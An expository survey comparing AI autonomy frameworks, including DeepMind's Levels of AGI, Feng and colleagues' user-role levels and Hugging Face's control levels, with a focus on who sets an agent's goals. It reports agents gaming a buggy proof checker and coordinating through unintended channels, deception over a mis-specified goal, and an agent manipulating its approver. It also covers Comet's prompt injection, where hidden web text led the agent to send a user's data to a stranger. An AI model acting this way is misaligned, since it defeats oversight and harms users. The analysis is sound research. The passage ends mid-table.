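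In *Autonomy*, a later short paper, Luck and d'Inverno hold that, by definition, nobody can control a truly autonomous agent from outside. They accept that designers can have a great deal of influence by giving the agent motivations that constrain and guide it from within, and they still count it as autonomous. They add that many problems don't need autonomous agents, and that autonomy in this strong sense could be very dangerous in a tank or a missile.

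One defence of calling agents with built-in motives autonomous is that humans did not choose their basic motives either. Castelfranchi's list of where goals come from puts evolution and engineering under the same heading, "inborn/given". If people can form their own plans to satisfy a hunger that evolution gave them, a robot's plans need not belong to the engineer who built in its motives. The parallel is only partly convincing, because a manufacturer usually has a specific purpose for its product, whereas evolution has none for us. But it does show that built-in motives alone can't rule out autonomy over ends, because if they did, nobody would have it.

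Another defence is that an agent may not keep the goal it starts with. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. He is criticising the common view that an AI could never rationally do this, because an agent judges any change by its current goal, and giving up a goal is normally a bad way to achieve it. For example, a program whose only goal was to win at chess would expect to win fewer games if it came to prefer poetry, so it would refuse the change. Totschnig replies that this argument rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. If he is right, an agent could come to have a goal that its designer neither wrote nor foresaw.

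There are two problems with using this against the objection. First, some apparent changes of goal only specify an existing goal more precisely. An agent that starts with the goal of reducing suffering and later learns that fish feel pain may begin to campaign against trawlers. Like Charlene, the would-be surgeon-general who turned to law, it has changed almost everything except its most general end. Second, the designer also built the process that turns a better understanding into a new goal, so a determined critic can trace even the new goal back to the designer.

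That second reply is too broad. It would make the designer the source of every goal the agent ever pursues, including goals the designer tried to prevent. "The designer set the end" would then be true of every artificial agent, so it wouldn't help describe any of them. It is more useful to ask how much of the end the built-in motivation determines. "Fix tyres onto cars" determines it almost completely. Learning progress determines much less, since it leads the kitchen arm to cups today and possibly to knives next month, and the engineer who wrote the formula may not be able to predict either. Agent B's "something worthwhile" determines hardly anything.

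On this view, the objection is correct about the tyre robot and about Molina's car, whose developer chose the traffic rules it obeys. The objection is much weaker against Agent B, because nobody at the company that built B chose the project. The company may well still be responsible for what B does with the money, and a court might hold it liable.

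## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Researchers disagree about where to draw that line, and some argued that chatbots had already crossed it in 2023. *Position*, better known as *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), proposed a series of levels instead of a single line, using the levels of driving automation as a model. Morris and colleagues wrote the paper at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, and have revised it since.

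The paper contains two scales. The first grades what a system can do, and the second grades how a person and a system divide the work.

### Performance and generality

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, whatever process it uses, and shouldn't require deployment. It should cover both how well the system performs and the range of tasks it can handle. The tasks should be mental rather than physical, and should include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They should also be ones that people value. Finally, a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI as well as the endpoint.

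These principles lead to a grid, which measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill and separates narrow systems from general ones:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0: No AI** | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| **1: Emerging** | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
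| **2: Competent** | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| **3: Expert** | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| **4: Exceptional** | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| **5: Superhuman** | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so a few outstanding skills don't raise it. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Level 1 (Emerging) overall. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" to mean the Competent level and describes current models as still not general enough for it.

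Both dimensions of the grid measure performance on tasks that somebody else chooses, so neither concerns goals. An AI can still have great freedom over means. In one of the nine definitions, Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. The AI could open a shop, trade shares or sell software, but its end would be fixed. Morris and colleagues approved of the task's complexity but warned that aiming only at profit could create alignment problems, meaning mismatches between what an AI does and what people want from it.

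### Six levels of autonomy

A capable system doesn't have to work unsupervised, so Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0: No AI** | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil, typing in a text editor | Those that exist already |
| **1: AI as a Tool** | The human fully controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Using a search engine, a grammar checker or an app that translates signs | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
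| **2: AI as a Consultant** | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a human invokes it | Summarising documents, generating code, recommending most of someone's entertainment | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| **3: AI as a Collaborator** | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess program, socialising with AI personalities | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
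| **4: AI as an Expert** | The AI drives the interaction, and the human gives guidance and feedback or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Widespread ennui, mass loss of jobs, decline of human exceptionalism |
| **5: AI as an Agent** | "Fully autonomous AI" | Autonomous personal assistants | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues match each autonomy level with the AGI levels that "unlock" it, meaning those at which people could deploy and adopt it successfully. Emerging AGI, such as a 2023 chatbot, makes the Consultant level likely and the Collaborator level possible. The Agent level becomes likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. These pairings describe when deployment could succeed, so a company could still release an autonomous assistant too early.

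Unlocking a level of autonomy also does not oblige anyone to use it. Designers and users choose a style of interaction, and the best choice may be well below the highest level available. For example, even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, someone learning to drive will still need a car that she has to drive herself.

Morris and colleagues describe styles of interaction to help with this choice. They see earlier scales, such as the ten levels of 1978, as centred on the computer because those scales measured how much control a designer gives up to it. They also cite Shneiderman's observation that automation isn't zero-sum, so a highly automated system can still be under a high degree of human control. For example, a modern camera sets its own focus and exposure, while the photographer decides what to photograph.

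A single list of six levels can't show that the camera has plenty of freedom over means but none over ends.

### Goals in the six definitions

Goals appear only in the definition of the Collaborator, which involves "interactive coordination of goals & tasks". The examples suggest that these are subgoals of the user's own end, though the phrase could also mean that the AI has ends of its own and negotiates over them. A chess player who trains with a program wants to play better, and might coordinate with it on whether to practise openings or endgames this week. Someone who chats with an AI personality for entertainment also starts from an end of his own.

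An AI Expert "drives" the interaction, and it can do so whether or not it chooses the end. In the protein-folding example, people chose the end. Biologists want to know a protein's shape, and an AI system predicts it from the protein's amino acid sequence. An AI that drove a whole research programme might also decide which diseases to study, and it would fit the definition equally well.

The word "human" in these definitions also does not distinguish between principals. A recommender system is a Consultant because the viewer invokes it, but the company that runs it decides what it should maximise, such as viewing time. If recommendations radicalise the viewer, the company's goal may matter more than how often he opened the app.

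### Two readings of "AI as an Agent"

The definition of the top level can mean two things. On one reading, the user sets the end and the AI chooses the means. If a user asks it to organise a wedding, it books the venue, hires the band and negotiates with the caterer by itself. On the other reading, the AI also chooses its own ends. It might decide that a charity auction is worthwhile and organise one without being asked.

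The example of a personal assistant suggests that the agent's end is assigned, since an assistant normally works on somebody else's business, but it isn't conclusive, because good assistants also take the initiative. An assistant that noticed its user's failing health and arranged a check-up would be pursuing a goal the user had never set, though presumably for the user's sake.

Morris and colleagues also assume that a fully autonomous AI can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and "knows when to consult humans". They cite *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, whose title again suggests a system that helps someone. If the AI has to consult people, those people presumably still have authority over something. But an agent could decide for itself to hold a charity auction, act in line with human values throughout and ask for advice about the difficult parts. Alignment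 limits which ends an agent may choose but doesn't require a person to choose them.

The order of the levels is the best evidence for the second reading. A Collaborator coordinates goals with a person as an equal, and at the next level the person only gives guidance and feedback. If the pattern continued, an Agent would set its goals alone. But the definitions mention goals only once, at Level 3, and after that describe who drives the interaction, which weakens the argument.

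Misalignment, which Morris and colleagues list as a risk of this level, can arise from an end that people assigned, so it is not further evidence that the Agent has its own ends. In their example of an extreme risk, an AI outperforms its operators and deceives them to achieve a "mis-specified goal". People gave the AI that goal and described it badly. Concentration of power, the other risk, also fits an assigned end, because anyone who commanded thousands of obedient and highly capable assistants would become very powerful.

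The first reading therefore has somewhat more support, but the paper doesn't settle the matter. Morris and colleagues designed the table to show that better models make new styles of interaction possible and that each style brings its own risks, and it does this well. It leaves out who sets the goal, which matters little for a grammar checker but more at Level 5. An assistant that picks its own projects may need limits on what it can pick, whereas one that follows a badly worded instruction just needs a better instruction.

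*Levels of AGI* could have settled who owns the goals in one sentence, as *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, does when it states that goal ownership "remains with the human across all autonomy levels". As the level rises in that framework, the agent takes over execution, then forming tasks, then breaking goals into parts, and finally interpreting them. Even at the top levels, the agent only makes the human's goals more specific.

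*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls a system autonomous if nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, regardless of where those goals came from. A car that people call autonomous is only "delegated" if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An AI wedding planner that nobody could withdraw from the task would be autonomous, even though a user had assigned it the wedding.

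This definition captures a real danger, because an agent with an assigned goal can still do harm if nobody can change that goal. But the source of the goal also matters to a supervisor. Knowing whether anyone had asked for what the agent was doing would help the supervisor decide when to override it.

### Agents A and B on the autonomy levels

Agent A, which writes a report on an assigned subject, could be a Consultant because its user invoked it for one piece of work, much like a user who wants documents summarised. It could also be an Agent because it decides how to do everything and works without supervision until it delivers the report. The definitions don't specify whether the request or the lack of supervision counts for more.

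Agent B is probably an Expert. It drives the interaction by choosing a project and proposing each step. The person who approves the steps gives it a strict form of feedback. The agent can't be fully autonomous on either reading, because that person can block any action. An evaluator might even consider it a Tool because a human controls everything it does, although that human doesn't control the task.

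The two readings come apart when only the source of Agent A's subject changes:

| | Level 5 means free means for an assigned end | Level 5 means free means and its own ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A, with an assigned subject** | Level 5, if lack of supervision decides | Level 4 at most |
| **Agent A, with a subject it picked** | Level 5 is the nearest fit | Level 5 |
| **Agent B** | Probably Level 4 | Probably Level 4 |

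On the first reading, Agent A stays at Level 5 when it begins to pick its own subjects, as it did on Molina's scale. On the second, its level rises. An evaluator who reports that Agent A is at Level 5 would therefore have to say which reading she used.

### Goals in Google DeepMind's later work

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Morris co-authored, returns to the question of capability. It proposes testing a system on ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and comparing its scores with those of adults who have completed secondary education. One of the abilities it lists is "goal setting and maintenance", which means setting and keeping goals that organise and direct action.

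A high score on this ability wouldn't show that a system chooses its own ends, because a goal can serve another person's end. A cook who decides to buy watercress for a salad that somebody else ordered is setting such a goal. The tests would measure only what a system can do, and Burnell and colleagues leave its tendencies for separate study. The tests also wouldn't show what the system's principals allow, since an owner might forbid an agent from choosing an end even if it is able to.

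Genewein and colleagues, whose report concerns AI beyond the human level, take a more abstract approach. They base their idea of intelligence on a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom are co-authors of the report. In its usual form, the measure gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Each environment has its own reward function, which the agent doesn't choose. The most intelligent agent possible, on this measure, would be supremely good at choosing means and would need no autonomy over ends at all.

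The report also describes cases in which developers assigned goals to a group of agents and gave them an automatic evaluator and a large amount of computing power. When standard approaches failed, the agents regularly began to coordinate, sometimes through communication channels that nobody intended them to use, and to try others.

Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents then told their peers about the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

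The cheats changed what counted as proving a conjecture, so they interfered with the specification of their goal. The whistleblowers are harder to classify. Nobody had told them to police the conference, which suggests they adopted an end of their own, but they may equally have been defending the end everyone started with, which was to prove the original conjectures.

Google DeepMind's work on delegation comes closest to stating who sets the goal. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) examine how a person or an AI can safely hand work to another. The delegator supplies the objective and may change it during the work. In *atomic execution*, the agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task. In *open-ended delegation*, it may break an objective into parts and pursue subgoals. At the extreme, an agent with "full autonomy" has autonomy over means, because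 it can pursue any number of subgoals without explicit checks or permission.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect highly subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, to need a person who specifies what counts as good. They treat subjectivity, autonomy and monitoring as separate features of a delegated task, so they can describe the task more fully than a single level could.

Two of their proposals give agents some say over ends. They want an agent to question a request that passes its safety filters but is ambiguous in context, and to reject a malicious one. They also consider fully autonomous agents that people would have to trust with moral decisions, though they doubt people will ever permit such agents.

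This use of "full autonomy" supports the first reading of "AI as an Agent", but only indirectly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero didn't help write the 2023 table. Their paper is also about delegation, so it assumes a delegator, much as Molina assumes a user, and an agent that chooses all its own ends is outside its main subject.

Tomašev and colleagues' most useful proposal for tracing goals concerns long chains of delegation, in which a user gives a task to one agent, which passes parts of it to a second, which may pass them on again. Because the user can't reasonably check the last agent in the chain, they suggest points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. A supervisor could use it to trace Agent A's subject back to its user,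 even if three other agents had passed it along. If Agent A had picked the subject itself, the record would lead back only to Agent A.

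## Scales based on what people still control

The top level of Google DeepMind's autonomy table doesn't make clear who sets the goal. Several later scales define each level by what people still control. That can include the goal, so such a scale could in principle record who sets it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a decision developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak agent can have a lot if its job is simple enough.

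They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they describe as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. In these examples agency depends on the agent's tools, although choosing an end might seem to belong under agency too, since it sounds like part of forming an intention. The five levels grade only autonomy.

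### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name each level after the role that the user plays:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls the agent must offer | Example (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it | User-managed planning; invocation or approval before actions | Microsoft Copilot |
| **2** | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its work | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
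| **3** | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, and requests changes | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| **4** | Approver | Removes obstacles and approves consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | Devin |
| **5** | Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager |

They don't generally recommend the top level and accept that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They can imagine exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and for material so complex that a user who intervened would make the result worse.

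### One request at all five levels

To show that autonomy can vary by itself, Feng and colleagues follow one agent through the five levels while keeping its model, its tools, the computer it works on and the user's request the same. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At Level 1, the user does the planning. When she opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries. It summarises a report if she clicks a button, and it suggests completions when she starts writing code to analyse a dataset.

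At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. She gives the agent the reports to read but handles the hypotheses and data analysis herself. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells her, and she decides it can skip the article. If it begins to invent references, she can take over.

At Level 3, the agent's plan includes writing research questions and finding data to answer them. The user would rather see the questions before the agent considers any data, so the agent removes the data step from its plan. It also checks its references with her. She can pause the agent and ask for changes, but she can't edit its work herself.

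At Level 4, the agent shows her the plan without asking for comments. It writes more detailed research questions, chooses datasets and contacts her when an analysis tool requires an access key. Before it writes the report, it asks her to confirm that she wants a casual document in bullet points.

At Level 5, the agent writes and revises its research questions, downloads data from government agencies and earlier economics papers, analyses the data and polishes the report. The user can watch the agent or switch it off.

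At every level the user asks to understand an economic impact, so the end stays the same. The means change between levels, and so does who specifies the end. "Economic impact" could refer to jobs, wages, productivity or share prices, and an excellent report on share prices won't help someone who is worried about jobs. The research questions determine which of these the report covers. The user chooses the questions at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3 the agent proposes them and the user can object, and from Level 4 the agent chooses them alone.

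The levels therefore reflect freedom to specify a goal, but they combine it with freedom to choose the means. One Level 3 agent might consult its user about the research questions, while another might consult its user only about the references. The first user has much more influence over what she will learn, even though both agents are at the same level.

### Whoever makes the first request

Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as the entity, human or AI, that "issues an initial request for the agent's services". This definition largely prevents their scale from recording autonomy over ends, because every level describes how involved the user is after making the request. Even a Level 5 agent, which makes all the decisions in its work, starts with a goal given by its user.

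The definition makes more sense if the user is someone other than the agent, although it doesn't require this. On that reading, an agent that starts work on its own idea has no user and therefore no level. If an agent could be its own user, one that picked its own subject and then approved each of its own steps would be at Level 1, because its "user" would be so closely involved.

Voyager, one of the Level 5 examples, comes close to this. It plays the video game Minecraft and proposes its own tasks. Its developers gave it the general aim of discovering as many different things as it can, so those tasks are subgoals of an assigned end. It still has far more choice about what to do next than an agent that has to write a report on generative AI, and both are at Level 5.

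The user can also be another AI agent. In Feng and colleagues' example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. If the medical agent replies with a question, it doesn't become the chatbot's user, because it didn't make the initial request.

A level then describes the relation between two machines. Suppose the medical agent needs approval to book a blood test, and the chatbot can give it. The medical agent is then at Level 4, even though no person has approved anything. Anyone who relies on "Level 4" as a sign of human oversight would need to know who the approver is.

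Feng and colleagues expect groups of agents to work best with a mixture of levels, or with many Level 2 agents. A group of only Level 1 agents would stall, because each would be waiting for an operator to assign it a task. A group of only Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer or audit. By their definition of a user, the Level 5 group would also need a request from outside to start, though probably just one.

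One of their open questions about Level 4 is whether an agent whose goals conflict with the user's might take advantage of a bored approver and gradually persuade her to allow riskier actions. Such a conflict doesn't affect the agent's level, so an agent that secretly pursued its own end could remain at Level 4 as long as it kept asking for approval.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates*, which state the highest level at which an agent can operate. The body could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company. A developer would give it a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument supported by evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could then read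 the certificate before working with the agent.

One purpose is to improve safety assessments. AI companies often treat an agent's ability to complete a task by itself, such as earning money, as a warning sign. Suppose a Level 5 agent can do this and a Level 4 agent fails only because it needs a user to click "approve". Feng and colleagues point out that the two agents are about equally risky in practice, although a pass-or-fail test would give them different results.

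A certificate applies to a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and environment, and the developer must renew it if these change. Some changes of goal would therefore require renewal. For example, a company that rewrote its agent's standing instructions from "answer questions about accounts" to "sell more insurance" would need a renewed certificate, because those instructions are a prompt. The certificate wouldn't cover the requests that users make later, and it wouldn't show whether the agent was free to ignore them.

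### Assisted evaluation

To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*, in which a person or another AI system stands by to help the agent with a set of benchmark tasks. The evaluator first chooses a success threshold *T* and then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches *T*, it is at Level 5.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who gives Level 4 help, such as approving or rejecting actions.
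3. If it still falls short, the user becomes more involved in each round, first as a consultant and then as a collaborator and an operator.
4. The evaluator examines a log of what the user did in the round that reached *T*, and assigns the level that matches it.

If *s*(*L*) is the agent's success rate with the help typical of level *L*, its level is roughly

level = max { *L* : *s*(*L*) ≥ *T* }

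For example, if *T* is 80% and an agent succeeds on 55% of the tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice, it is at Level 3. A Level 1 result takes five rounds, so an evaluator may save money by starting at the level she expects.

The procedure does not fully match the definition of autonomy. A developer could build an incompetent agent that users can control only by switching it off. It would be at Level 5 by design, but the evaluation would put it much lower because it needs so much help to succeed. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to measure autonomy separately from capability, but the help an agent needs depends partly on its capability.

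A more basic problem makes autonomy over ends hard to detect. The evaluator supplies the task and scores the agent on it, so an agent that is free to choose its own ends but accepts this one will get the same result as an agent that can only do as it's told.

An agent that uses its freedom to choose its own ends will score lower on this kind of scale. Suppose an evaluator tells an agent to check a company's invoices, and it decides that planning the staff party would be more worthwhile. The agent keeps working on the party, so the user steps in and gradually takes over nearly all the checking. The evaluator then records Level 1, the lowest score for autonomy, because the agent replaced the end it was given.

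To detect whether an agent chooses its own ends, an evaluator has to leave that choice open at some point, for instance by giving the agent tools and time but no task, or by letting it decline the task without penalty. Adding more or harder tasks wouldn't reveal this choice.

### Who controls the program's flow

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define levels of autonomy by the agent's code instead of the user's role. They wrote the paper at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and adapted the levels from one of its software guides. At each higher level, the model controls more of what the surrounding program does. The examples here are set in an imaginary shop that uses a language model to answer its email.

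| Level | What the model does | Who controls what | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple processor** | Produces output with no effect on the program's flow | People control everything | It drafts a reply for an employee to read |
| **Router** | Chooses between paths | People control how each function works, the system when it runs | It sends the email to billing or to repairs |
| **Tool call** | Chooses a tool and its inputs | People control what the program does, the system how | It looks up the customer's order |
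| **Multi-step agent** | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | People control which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how | It works on the complaint until it considers it resolved |
| **Fully autonomous agent** | Writes new code and runs it | The system | It writes a program to process the refund |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase with each transfer of control. Language models make mistakes that look correct. A person who reads a draft can catch a mistake, but a multi-step agent may base its next ten steps on it. At the first four levels, developers still decide which code the agent can use, so they can limit the damage, for example by blocking communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code might create functions that nobody planned for, including ones that bypass its safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues find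 no clear benefit in full autonomy, and the possible harms include deaths, so they conclude that developers should stop at semi-autonomous systems.

Their evidence is a review of research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news, which they sorted by 14 values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their best historical example is from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of missiles, but it is weaker evidence about software that writes its own code, because those computers didn't do that.

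The paper's claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also hard to reconcile with its own breakdown of the levels, which lists "complete automation of complex processes" as a benefit of full autonomy. It would be easier to defend the claim that semi-autonomous systems offer most of the benefits at a much lower risk.

The argument is almost entirely about means. In the sample code for the top level, the program creates new code from a variable called `user_request`, so even the fully autonomous agent begins with someone else's goal. This focus on means causes some confusion when Mitchell and colleagues reply to people who favour full autonomy. They cite Totschnig for the view that a general AI would be fully autonomous, and answer that people should always keep some control. But Totschnig uses "fully autonomous" to describe an AI that can change its final goal. An agent could write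 all its own code and never change its final goal, or could in principle change that goal without writing any code.

They treat *proactivity*, the extent to which a system pursues goals that no user has directly specified, as a separate feature. Their example is an agent that monitors a refrigerator and buys whatever is running out, without its owner's knowledge. A very simple router could do this by checking the milk and ordering more when it is low, yet it would rank well below an agent that wrote a program on request. Even so, the refrigerator agent doesn't quite choose its own ends, because it was sold to keep the refrigerator full and buying milk is a subgoal of that.

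### What an agent can do and what it may do

A company that wants to deploy an agent has to decide how much of its ability to permit. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, compare this to employment, where someone may be perfectly able to do a job but still need a manager's approval. They credit Feng and colleagues with describing human roles clearly, but object that the user-role levels give an organisation no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what might go wrong. Their framework, from July 2026, has one scale for capability (C1 to C5) and another for permission (A1 to A5):

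| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What the agent may do (A) | What people do at this permission level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Recognise patterns and return results | Perform a small task when someone calls it | Carry out the work |
| **2** | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, but not act | Give instructions |
| **3** | Plan and use tools for a task that people define | Act under supervision | Supervise |
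| **4** | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Act without approval of individual steps | Set goals and constraints |
| **5** | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Make decisions within authorised policies | Set policies |

The capability level is an upper limit on the permission level, so an agent at C3 can't have permission above A3. Reviewers start from that limit and ask whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider the next level down. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

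Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. In it, a supervising agent passes work to other agents that detect gaps, read logs and start repair jobs. Each of these agents is at C3, but together they can plan and complete a request to "find and fix" gaps, which puts the whole system at C4. The company limits it to A3 because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data.

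The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at level C3, and at A2 it may only advise. A wrong decision about equipment size is hard to reverse once the equipment is down a well. These cases show that reviewers can use the framework, though both come from the company that designed it. Zheng and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether different reviewers would assign the same levels.

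The permission scale mentions goals in its column for what people do. People set goals at A4 and only policies at A5, which suggests that an A5 agent chooses at least some goals itself. Its freedom to do so depends on the policy. If a factory's policy is to fill all customer orders at the lowest safe cost, an agent that sets this week's production targets is choosing subgoals. If the policy only forbids certain things, such as breaking the law or spending more than a fixed sum, the agent may have to decide what the factory is for. Zheng and colleagues write of "policy intent", which sounds more like the first kind of policy, but their definition of A5 doesn't exclude the second.

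The scale also gives an agent this freedom only after people have stopped supervising it. A cautious company might instead want an agent that proposes its own goals while a person approves each action. If the company applied the separation of capability from permission directly to goals, it could record that an agent is able to choose a goal but isn't allowed to.

### Thirty products on the user-role levels

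Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the user-role levels to 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025. An agent had to reach at least Level 2 to be included. Most products cover a range of levels:

| Type of product | Number | Typical levels |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat applications with tools** | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| **Browser agents** | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| **Business workflow agents** | 13 | 1 to 2 while someone designs them, 3 to 5 once deployed |

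ChatGPT Agent ranges from Level 2 to Level 4, and Perplexity's browser, Comet, ranges from Level 4 to Level 5. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ranges from Level 1 to Level 4, depending on whether its user has it discuss a plan or lets it act without asking.

Staufer and colleagues based their ratings on public documents and demonstrations, not on assisted evaluations or other experiments. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off switch at Level 5, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop HubSpot's Breeze agents, which they rate at Level 5 once deployed.

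They also state that by "autonomy" they mean automation without a person in the loop, not "independent volition". A separate entry requirement, called *goal complexity*, covers goals. An agent must be able to pursue a high-level objective, such as making money, by breaking it into subgoals. In practice, it must take at least three actions with tools on its own from a general instruction. The requirement is about how demanding a goal the agent can handle, regardless of who set it.

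The initial request is becoming harder to identify. Six of the 30 products in the Index can start work in response to an event, such as an email arriving, and finish it without human involvement. If a customer's complaint triggers a refund, the user might be the customer or the employee who configured the agent months earlier. The employee is the better candidate because the agent is serving the company's end, but she may not know that the task exists.

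The other finding concerns *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Security researchers found in 2025 that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands. If a person asked it to summarise such a page, it might send her private data to a stranger without her knowledge. She is still the user and Comet's level is unchanged, but it is now pursuing the stranger's goal.

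### Agents A and B on the three scales

Agent A writes a report on an assigned subject without supervision, and Agent B chooses its own project but needs approval for every action. The scales place them as follows, along with a version of Agent A that picks its own subject:

| | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues (permission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A, assigned subject** | Level 5, or 4 if it asks for help when stuck | Multi-step or fully autonomous agent | A4 |
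| **Agent A, own subject** | No user; Level 5 is the nearest fit | No change | A5 at least, if anyone has permitted it |
| **Agent B** | Level 1 or Level 4 | Probably a multi-step agent | A3 |

Agent B doesn't fit the user-role levels well. A person approves each action, which is typical of Level 1, but a Level 1 user also does the planning, and B plans for itself. In an assisted evaluation, approvals count as Level 4 help, so B could reach Level 4 if it needed no other help. Its choice of project doesn't affect either result.

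On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the two agents may well rank equally, because both decide what to do next using functions that people have provided. Agent A would arguably move to the top if it wrote and ran a short program to draw a chart for its report, but its rank would not change if it decided to write about something else.

The permission scale is the only one of the three where changing who sets the goal can change an agent's level. People set the goals at A4, so an agent with permission to pick its own subject must be above A4. But if Agent A picks a subject without permission, its permitted level is still A4, and it has broken the terms of its deployment.

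## Frameworks that give goals a scale of their own

On Zheng and colleagues' permission scale, an agent gains some control over goals only at the level where people have also stopped supervising its steps. A framework that scores control over goals separately from supervision could avoid linking the two.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and draw four properties from them. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. *Goal complexity* is how complicated a goal the agent can form or pursue, and *generality* is how many kinds of task it can handle. They grade each property from 0 to 5, and the four grades make up an agent's "agentic profile".

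The seven definitions differ on whose goals an agent pursues. In one from 1997, the agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while in another from 1999, it meets its "design objectives". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that theorists disagree about the nature of goals, but they grade goal complexity, which they consider the crucial characteristic.

They adapted their autonomy grades from the levels of driving automation. The goal complexity grades are new:

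| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | None: the system acts only as its principal dictates | None: it has no goal, so it isn't an agent |
| **1** | Restricted: it does one automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else | Minimal: it pursues a single goal fairly directly |
| **2** | Partial: it does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Low: it pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
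| **3** | Intermediate: it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Intermediate: it breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
| **4** | High: it does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them | High: it balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves |
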